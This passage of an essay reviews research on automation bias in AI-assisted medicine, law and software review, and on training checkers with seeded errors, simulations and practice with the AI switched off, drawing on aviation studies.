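The best-known comparison of novices and experts is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

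| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Brain scans cleared without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Same scans cleared with a false AI finding | 23% | 47% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but a department would not have noticed while the AI was right, because all three groups of mammogram readers did equally well then. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The brain-scan readers seemed to resist the AI's errors better, but each of their percentages comes from only 30 readings by a handful of people.

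Medical students also appear easier to mislead than doctors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 photographs of skin conditions to each of 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The AI was wrong on two or three of the 12. Wrong suggestions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, but it had little room to fall because they had named the right condition only 11.5% of the time without AI.

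Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. After adjustments, this group was about seven percentage points larger among the students than among the physicians, with a plausible range from almost zero to 13. However, the group could include people who can't do the task as well as people who follow the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two pictures in a row wrong almost four times in five, and so could count as deferential. Some of the gap between students and physicians may come from a difference in how much they know about skin diseases.

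In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes the difference between experts and less experienced people to how they use the AI's explanations. An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while someone less experienced can end up treating it as part of the evidence.

### Experts who followed the AI anyway

Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice, even after training in how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in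 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other doctors.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from doctors losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than being misled by a wrong one. It also did not include untrained doctors, so the course may have helped without solving the problem.

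The American physician Warm cites a study of knee scans in which 45.5% of the mistakes that clinicians made with AI came from following its errors. This happened at every level of expertise. He also cites an experiment in which British general practitioners changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 5.2% of cases after receiving advice from prescribing software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

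Even where experts do better, the comparisons don't show that doing routine cases gave them the advantage. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has read many ordinary scans, but has probably also spent years correcting residents' reports, which is practice at checking. Doctors who were poor at the work may have left it. Those who remain may be more confident about disagreeing with a suggestion, and they learned before AI was common. To isolate the effect of routine cases, researchers would have to vary the number that trainees do.

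### Junior and senior code reviewers

Long before AI, software developers commonly reviewed one another's changes before adding them to a product. Studies of this practice mostly find that more experienced reviewers catch more defects. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that defects were more likely to survive into released software when reviewers had done less reviewing or knew the project less well. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarises research by Porter and colleagues, which found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found and that changing the review procedure made almost no difference.

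*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found the opposite in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Perhaps the project gave them the most complicated changes, or they had too many reviews to do each one carefully. Teams don't assign reviewers at random, so the figures in this study and in those that favour experience mix a reviewer's skill with the difficulty of the code.

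Evidence on AI-written code comes mostly from what developers say they do. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), people with more years of experience reported reading such code more carefully, though the correlation was modest (0.27). A quarter of respondents said they read every line thoroughly before running it, and another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors. The survey did not test whether careful readers caught more errors.

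Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 professionals, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background, all of whom made software by describing what they wanted to an AI. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI code, including its weaknesses. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-programmers. Less experienced people also had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong, and tended to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging it. They already know that AI makes mistakes, so a general warning about this would probably help them little.

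In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 15 software engineers use AI on tasks with security risks. One group had started work before AI coding tools, another had adopted the tools mid-career, and the third had used them throughout their careers. Experience did not reliably predict who did well, but with so few engineers, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for any group.

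A developer may reject AI code out of prejudice rather than good judgment, which is another reason to measure false alarms. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told participants that a human had written one fix and AI the other, although AI had written both. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. A reviewer with this prejudice would catch some AI errors by luck but also reject plenty of good code.

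### Must a checker be able to do the work?

According to one view, people can check only work they could have done themselves, because they need their own answer to compare with the AI's. If so, a trainee who has never diagnosed patients alone can't become a good checker by reading an AI's diagnoses, however many they read.

The rival view is that checking is a separate skill. A newspaper editor can find a gap in a story without having reported it, and a theatre critic can judge a performance without being able to act. Fawzy and colleagues recommend teaching people to evaluate AI-generated code as a distinct skill. If this works, professions could let AI handle routine cases and train juniors in checking instead.

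Some answers are much easier to check than others. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 7,387, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 89 do. Similarly, a junior lawyer can look up whether a case cited by an AI exists without being able to write the argument that relies on it. A diagnosis has no such quick test, because checking one takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with finding polyps and tumours, where they can judge a marked spot with little effort, than with open-ended diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

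Being able to produce the right answer isn't enough to catch an AI's errors, though. The inexperienced readers of brain scans cleared as many of the scans without AI as the experts did, then changed their minds when the AI marked a false aneurysm. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who had already written down the right answer gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly disagreed with them. Both groups could do the task, but they either did not trust their own answers enough or could not tell when they should.

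Outside help with that judgment can improve results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light rating of each suggestion, based on the opinions of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The traffic light presumably showed them which suggestions to examine more closely. It did not teach them to notice errors without it, and a checker who depends on three more AI systems may miss an error that all of them share.

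### Learning from incorrect examples

If people can learn to check work without having done it themselves, studying wrong answers should be a good way to start. Education researchers have tested something close to this by giving students *worked examples*, or problems with step-by-step solutions, some of which were incorrect.

In *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (2007), Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested whether studying incorrect solutions helps students learn probability. Students who already knew a fair amount applied the ideas to unfamiliar problems better after studying a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. Pointing out where the errors were helped the weaker students but not the stronger ones. This is a problem for training beginners as checkers, because checkers have to find the errors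 themselves.

Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson got a more encouraging result with younger learners in *The effectiveness of using incorrect examples to support learning about decimal magnitude* (2012). They had 74 pupils aged about nine to eleven compare either a correct solution with an incorrect one, or two correct solutions. The pupils who saw incorrect solutions learned more, regardless of how much they already knew about decimals. But they had the correct solution beside the wrong one, whereas an expert checker sees only the AI's answer, with nothing to indicate whether it is right.

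So beginners can probably learn from errors if someone shows them what is wrong. Both experiments mainly tested whether students learned mathematics, rather than how many errors they could later find in someone else's work. They are stronger evidence for teaching a subject with incorrect examples than for replacing problem-solving practice with them.

Research on debugging better supports the view that finding errors is a separate skill. In *An analysis of patterns of debugging among novice computer science students* (2005), Marzieh Ahmadzadeh, Dave Elliman and Colin Higgins studied beginners at a British university. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but fewer than half of the good programmers were good debuggers. This is what we would expect if debugging requires other abilities as well as programming. A student who can write a working program may still struggle to understand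 someone else's program or find where it fails.

That additional skill appears to be teachable. In *Cognitive objectives in a LOGO debugging curriculum* (1988), David Klahr and Sharon Carver taught children a step-by-step method for finding bugs in the programming language Logo. The children became better at debugging programs and at finding mistakes in written instructions unrelated to computers. But they were also learning to write Logo programs, so the study shows that teaching people to find errors adds to practice at doing the work, not that it can replace it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which also suggests that doing the work helps people learn to find errors in it.

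Code reviewers also routinely check code they have never worked on. A study cited in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) found that 67% to 86% of the developers who contributed to a module, a self-contained part of a program, did so only by reviewing changes. According to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024), modules were more likely to have defects when their reviewers lacked expertise in both writing and reviewing the code. This doesn't settle whether extensive reviewing can make up for having written little of the code. These reviewers had also generally written other code, which puts them in a very different position from someone who has never written a program.

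Checkers probably need both separate practice at finding errors and experience doing some of the work themselves, though not necessarily on every kind of case they will check. How much of each they need is unknown. Researchers could investigate this by giving three groups of trainees the same number of hours of practice. One group would work through cases themselves, one would check AI answers to the same cases, and one would do both. All three would get feedback and then check the same new set of AI outputs. If the group that only checked could tell wrong answers from right ones as well as the others (measured by d'), the professions would have much less reason to worry about trainees losing routine cases.

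### Noticing what is missing

Such a test should score two kinds of error separately. In an *error of commission*, as Warm uses the term, a person acts on an incorrect suggestion. In an *error of omission*, the person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. A radiologist can examine and reject a false mark on a scan, but when the AI misses a tumour, it leaves the scan unmarked, just as it would if there were no tumour.

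Trained readers find it hard to spot cancers that an AI has missed. In an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people able to find most of these cancers themselves can miss them when the software marks nothing.

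Omissions are harder still to catch for someone who has never done the work. An AI might draft a contract for the sale of a company and leave out the clause limiting how much the seller must pay if something goes wrong. A junior lawyer who has never drafted such a contract could check every sentence and miss the omission, because nothing in the text is incorrect. A lawyer who has drafted them would expect the clause and notice that it was missing.

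Code has the same problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. The results don't measure how well people do, but they show that detection depends heavily on the type of error. An AI reviewer found textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, every time. When the bug broke a business rule that the code did not mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and the bugs that reviewers always found had clues in the code. A reader can't tell that a function charging a 5% late fee is wrong without knowing that the customer agreed to 4%.

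People who know what a piece of work should contain don't always look for it. None of the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed included security requirements in their first instructions to the AI, although some had just explained the relevant risks in an interview. The AI then tended to produce code that worked but lacked protections, so the engineers had to notice the gaps during review. Some had started asking the AI, after it finished, whether any security concerns remained.

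A checklist could help junior lawyers and developers catch omissions more reliably, by telling them to look for things they have not yet learned from experience to expect, such as a liability clause or a password check. Professions could write such lists for common omissions, and juniors could use them from their first week. But someone has to know what belongs on the list, and an unusual case may need something that nobody thought to include.

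## Can simulated cases replace the real ones?

Suppose the software that drafts chest X-ray reports misses a collapsed lung once in 1,000 scans. A resident who checks 50 drafts a day will meet this error about once a month, and may never find out if they miss it. A teacher with a bank of old scans could show the resident 30 examples in an afternoon, reveal the right answer after each one, and choose how obvious to make the errors.

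Practice on simulated cases is useful only if people who get better at them also get better at real ones. Researchers usually test people on more simulated cases, so there is much less evidence that the skills carry over to real cases than that people improve at simulated ones.

### Building a bank of seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that someone deliberately places in AI output to train or test a checker. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, propose using seeded errors to teach medical trainees to check notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to consultations. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* suggests simulated imaging work in which teachers deliberately misconfigure the AI. A hospital that wanted residents to practise checking AI-drafted X-ray reports could proceed like this:

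1. Collect old scans for which surgery, a biopsy or later scans settled the diagnosis.
2. Run the AI on them and keep its genuine errors. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, used genuine errors when they asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong.
3. Add errors that the AI makes too rarely to collect, for example by deleting a finding or swapping left and right. Radiologists then confirm that each report contains only the intended error.
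4. Ask the resident to accept each report, correct it or refer it to a senior, and to say how confident they are. For some scans, the resident writes a reading before seeing the AI's.
5. Show the right answer immediately and mark the error on the scan.
6. Record the catch rate and false alarm rate for each type of error, and compare them with the resident's confidence.
7. Test the resident on unfamiliar scans, once straight after training and again some months later.

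Raka and colleagues would start with planted errors of a single type and move on to subtler ones. Later, trainees would get notes in which every fact is right but the emphasis misrepresents the doctor's reasoning. Raka and colleagues cite research in which omissions were the most common error in AI-drafted notes, so omissions should probably make up a large share of the bank.

They would not let trainees check AI notes until they had learned to write their own, so their plan adds to practice in writing notes rather than replacing it. They haven't tested the plan yet. They also say no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in notes from AI scribes.

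*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop on appraising AI output. The share of residents who felt confident doing this rose from 60% before the workshop to 80% after it, but the surveys didn't test whether they caught more errors. If they caught no more than before, the extra confidence could make them worse checkers.

### Learning from hundreds of images

Banks of medical images without any AI output are older. Some use *perceptual training*, in which people judge one image after another with immediate feedback instead of learning rules. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) tested this with about 140 people with no medical training. Participants decided whether each hip X-ray showed a fracture, and if they were wrong, they saw it again with arrows pointing to any fracture.

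Chen and colleagues estimate that the five best novices in a group would match qualified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes. The average novice had not reached the level of junior residents after 1,280 images. The novices had only one question to answer and took the test straight after training. A radiologist who reads a hip X-ray at work must also look for problems such as bone tumours, which the team had excluded from the images.

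In the experiment, showing people 320 images twice worked as well as showing them 640 different ones. Training them only on images that earlier participants had found difficult worked worse than training them on a random selection, so a bank containing only the subtlest AI errors might teach less than a mixed one.

Perceptual training has also helped beginners in other fields. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which medical students spent a median of 15 minutes classifying slides of skin tissue, and their accuracy rose by about 13%. Waechter and colleagues found that ECG practice with feedback also worked quickly. Getting people to finish can be harder. In *how much practice is enough*, 18 trainee paediatricians, or 56% of those eligible, completed all 234 cases in a bank of children's ankle X-rays.

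People who train on a bank of scans can apply only part of what they learn to new images, even images of the same kind. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, people got better at recognising tumours in X-rays they had not seen before, but what they learned about the background mostly applied to the X-rays they had trained on. A bank therefore needs scans from many different patients, even if trainees see each scan more than once.

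Software can also take on some of the teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound scans. On a test after training, those who studied cases with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

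Li and colleagues' trial is too small to support their conclusion that software can be nearly as effective as an expert teacher. If each group had four residents, the spread of their scores implies that expert teaching could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points better than the software to 9 points worse. The software's advantage over studying alone is more convincing, but test scores don't measure how well the residents later read their own patients' scans.

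Simulated patients can exercise more of a trainee's reasoning than single images. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, 1,066 medical students at five North American schools worked through up to 20 cases each. They ordered tests and justified their diagnoses, and the software scored each step. The quality of their justifications improved by 72% with practice. The study was observational, though, and the students may have improved partly because they got used to the software or learned from their other courses.

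### Simulated procedures

Endoscopy has better evidence from real patients. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology Training (2005–2025)* (Farooq, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) summarises Khan and colleagues' meta-analysis of virtual-reality simulators. Trainees who had practised on a simulator inspected the lining of the gut better and were more likely to complete procedures independently than those who had not. But simulator training was not clearly better than training on patients.

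This is encouraging for a hospital that wants beginners to make their first mistakes on a simulator, but it doesn't show that a simulator could replace most of a trainee's patients. Farooq and colleagues say simulators work best within a structured curriculum that also includes real patients.

*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, JAMA Surgery, 2025) reports a trial comparing AI and human teaching. It randomised 88 medical students to three groups, all of whom practised removing a brain tumour on a simulator while an AI system monitored their hand movements and detected errors. The first group heard corrections from the AI. In the second, a neurosurgical resident read out the AI's exact words. In the third, a resident saw which errors the AI had detected but explained them in their own way.

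The students then attempted a longer, more realistic operation without feedback. On a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), those with personal teaching averaged −0.14, compared with −0.35 for those taught by the AI and −0.32 for those who heard its words from a resident. On this task, a human teacher helped by adapting the AI's corrections to the student but added little by only repeating them.

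A single resident taught everyone in the best group, so the result may partly reflect that resident's skill as a teacher. The trial also had no group whose teacher worked without the AI's data, so it can't show that the data improved the teaching. The "realistic" operation took place on the same simulator, and the same AI scored it, so it is unknown whether the students would have done better in an operating theatre.

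### Mock deals and broken software

A law firm could build a mock transaction from a deal it closed five years ago. It would change the names and give a trainee the contracts, along with an AI summary that omits a clause letting a major customer cancel if the company is sold. The trainee would advise a partner playing the client, then negotiate against another trainee. If the real deal later led to a dispute, the firm would also know which clause caused it. In a mock hearing, a judge could ask the trainee about a case the AI cited for a point the case doesn't support.

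The University of New Hampshire's law school has a two-year programme that combines simulations like these with work for real clients. In *Ahead of the Curve* (2015), Alli Gerkman and Elena Harman found that its students outperformed lawyers who had joined the profession in the previous two years when both groups interviewed actors playing clients. The students had chosen to apply, so they may have been unusually motivated, and some of their advantage may have come from their work for real clients. The test was also a simulation, and it measured how well they interviewed rather than how well they caught errors.

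Software teams can make realistic exercises more easily because they keep a record of every change to their code. A teacher can undo an old bug fix and ask a junior to review the broken version. The bug is real, and the team already knows how to fix it. If automated tests cover it, the junior can find out within seconds whether a repair works. The teacher can also include correct AI-written changes to measure false alarms.

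Teams can rehearse outages too. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer tries to diagnose an outage, often based on a real one, while a colleague plays the system and describes what each command would show. This gives juniors practice at deciding where to look, which they mostly don't get when they are handed a file with a planted bug. The book draws on Google's own experience and doesn't compare engineers who did the exercise with others who didn't.

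### From planted errors to unexpected ones

A bank of simulated cases can only include errors that somebody already knows about. An experiment with an automated control system suggests that practice with known errors has a narrow benefit, rather than making people more alert to errors in general.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also raised no alarm during two of the ten faults in training.

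In the main session, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice), so the warned students had apparently learned as much from the first miss as the others had from training.

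The aid misdiagnosed the last fault. About three quarters of the students accepted its diagnosis, and those who had trained with misses did no better than the others. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same team, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. A bank of simulated cases should therefore include both false findings and omissions. Even careful checking may not be enough, because a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to reject it.

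*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' results are a little more hopeful, since their drill prevented many errors of one kind. But the experiment was small, and the students took the test on the simulator they had trained on.

Another approach is to teach people where a particular AI tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for failure patterns worth teaching in 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills. They counted a skill as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. Someone who had learned GPT-4o's pattern would still have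 no warning of the other 89% of its errors.

Teaching people these patterns helped them predict when the AI would fail, but it didn't make their answers more accurate when they worked with it. Stringham and colleagues point out that people who know the AI is probably wrong may still be unable to solve the problem themselves. A resident who has never learned to read scans would be in the same position.

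A hospital would also have to update its bank whenever it changed its software. Old errors could lead residents to distrust the AI on scans that it now reads well. Raka and colleagues think the lasting skill is working out how far to trust each new version. To practise this, trainees could check a batch of output from an unfamiliar model and try to find its weaknesses before the teacher reveals them.

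### Drills full of errors, work with few

Errors in a drill have to be common, or trainees would spend most of their time approving correct reports. Errors at work may be very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while laboratory search tasks usually include a target in half of trials.

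The trainee described earlier caught 18 of the 20 errors in 1,000 readings but wrongly rejected 100 correct readings. In a drill with 500 wrong readings and 500 correct ones, about 90% of that trainee's objections would be right. At work only 18 of 118 objections are right, so colleagues will soon complain, and the trainee will learn to object less and will miss more errors.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. Being a professional made no reliable difference. Shifts were larger in the smaller studies, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the average.

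The shift was larger when people got feedback after every case. This complicates the design of case banks, because immediate feedback is one of their main attractions. When errors are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that trainees were right to find nothing, so they come to expect no errors.

People can also score higher on a bank full of errors than they would on ordinary cases. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016) found that radiographers detected 87% of abnormalities in a bank with an unusually large share of abnormal images, but 79% in one that reflected their ordinary workload. Seeing too many errors may also lead people to avoid AI that is worth using. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with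 an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less.

A sensible compromise might be to teach with frequent errors, then gradually make them rarer and hold back the answers until the end of each batch. The hospital would judge residents on the last, realistic stage. That test would be long, but it would show whether a resident stays alert after 100 correct reports in a row.

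Employers can also plant errors in real work. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn straight away that the threat was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, the students found 76% of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra targets, and 68% when they didn't. The students did not raise more false alarms with the extra targets.

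But when students were looking for two different letters and all the extra targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking suggested that the extra targets drew the students' attention to similar shapes and didn't make them search more thoroughly. If the same is true of AI errors, planting swapped lefts and rights in residents' work won't help them notice a missing tumour.

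Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. A hospital that can afford a second reader may therefore gain little from planted errors, except a regular measure of how many its checkers catch.

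The rarity of real errors also makes it expensive to prove that drills work. Suppose training raises residents' catch rate at work from 60% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, a trial would need roughly:

errors per group ≈ 16 × 0.675 × 0.325 / 0.15² ≈ 156

Here 0.675 is the average of the two catch rates. If the AI gets 2% of scans wrong, each group would need to check about 7,800 scans, and experts would have to establish the right answer for each one. Differences between residents would increase the number of scans needed.

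### Judgment without an answer key

A biopsy can show whether a nodule was cancer, but no comparable test can show whether a client should have accepted a lower price in return for a stronger guarantee, or whether a team should have split its software into separate services. The outcome of the actual deal doesn't settle it either, because good advice can turn out badly.

Teachers can compare a trainee's answer with those of a panel of experts, as Raka and colleagues suggest for decisions about when to trust AI. This works well if the experts mostly agree. If only three out of five would accept the lower price, marking the other answer wrong teaches the trainee to imitate the majority. Marking the trainee's reasons would be better, for example by checking whether they noticed that the seller might not have the money to honour the guarantee.

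Real work often lacks good feedback on such questions too, so a simulation isn't necessarily worse. It lets several trainees work on the same problem and compare their reasoning, which a busy firm rarely has time for.

Simulations are worse at conveying how hard it can be to disagree. In a drill, a resident can reject an AI's report with a click, and probably suspects that some of the reports are wrong. At three in the morning in a real hospital, rejecting a report may mean waking a senior doctor and delaying an operation, and the resident will have to explain the decision if the AI turns out to be right. So a resident may know that a report looks wrong and still accept it. Teachers can add time pressure and an irritable colleague to a simulation, but the resident still knows that no patient is waiting.

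## Does practice with the AI switched off work?

A hospital that wants residents to practise on real patients can switch the AI off for some of them. This is one kind of *AI-off practice*, which also includes simulated work. People who recommend AI-off practice often fail to distinguish between four designs, which withhold the AI at different times and for different reasons.

| Design | What a radiology resident would do | What it should protect | Who it suits |
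|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations first | Read scans without AI for the first year or two, then start using it | The chance to build the skill at all | Trainees |
| Answer first | Write down a reading of each scan before seeing the AI's | The habit of forming an independent judgment | Trainees and experienced staff |
| Regular AI-off sessions | Use AI most days, but read without it every second Friday | Skills that fade without use | Mainly experienced staff |
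| Fading help | Get full help at first, then hints, then none | Progress towards independence, without leaving a beginner stuck | Trainees |

Practising with the AI off guards against deskilling, while learning the foundations before using AI guards against never-skilling. A radiologist with 20 years' experience already has the foundations but may lose them. A first-year resident has little to lose yet, and one AI-free day a fortnight would provide only a tenth of the unaided practice that residents used to get, though it could still test for false proficiency. Experienced doctors might also want help that is gradually withdrawn when they learn to diagnose an unfamiliar disease.

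A training programme can combine the designs. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes software for workplace learning that locks in the learner's first answer and later restricts help while the learner attempts a new task alone. The paper presents this as a design that has not been validated.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Flying with the autopilot off is a close equivalent of practice with the AI switched off, and aviation regulators have advised airlines on it for more than a decade. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload is low. The European regulator, EASA (2013), gave similar advice.

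The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) is more specific. It recommends that pilots at least periodically fly a whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides when, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. It advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

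The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that pilots should develop both the thinking and the hand skills from the start of training. It cautions that familiar, repetitive exercises may not reveal how skilled a pilot is, and recommends including some surprises. US airlines must train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, but the advice about ordinary flights is voluntary and based more on the regulators' judgment than on any trial of hand-flying schedules.

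Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to see which skills they had kept. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average. They controlled the aircraft well by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. With the autopilot and its guidance off, they strayed from their course on one of 48 occasions during arrival and from their altitude on five. On autopilot, they never strayed from their course and strayed from their altitude once.

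The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using charts and radio beacons. None of them practised this, even occasionally. Nearly all could still tune the radio and reach the first beacon. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error.

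Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. The pilots almost always noticed something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots failed to compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling failures in training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

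The team had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it couldn't measure how much skill they had lost, and navigating by beacon may simply be harder than holding a course. But the pattern matches the results of a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at skills such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

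AI-off practice should therefore exercise the thinking that AI takes over. A junior lawyer should decide which clauses a contract needs rather than just retype an old one. A developer should track down the cause of a bug. Typing out code by hand is not enough, and it did not improve quiz scores for the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study. Some of the practice cases should also contain a problem that nobody has warned the trainee about.

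Pilots may also be able to keep these skills with the automation on, by actively following what it is doing. Casner and colleagues suggest this because pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors. They could be right, although weak navigators may also find it harder to follow along. The researchers also doubt that people can reliably keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

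All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand and navigate by beacon before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if training puts less emphasis on manual flying. The study is therefore a better guide to today's senior radiologists than to residents who have had AI since their first week.

### What the trials measured

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in a university course on mathematical proof, which bears on whether trainees should learn the foundations before they get AI. In the experiment, 75 students got access to an AI support system two homework assignments earlier than the other 78. The early group scored 2.6 points higher on those assignments. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for their previous midterm scores, but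 this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher). The late group waited for only two assignments, so the result doesn't show whether a hospital should make residents wait a year.

Having trainees answer before they see the AI's answer has better support. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people practised school-level problems and then took a test on similar ones without help. They learned more from AI explanations than from seeing only the correct answers, and those who had tried the problems first benefited most. In a second experiment, explanations containing errors helped less than correct ones but more than answers alone. This is mildly reassuring about mis-skilling, at least in school mathematics.

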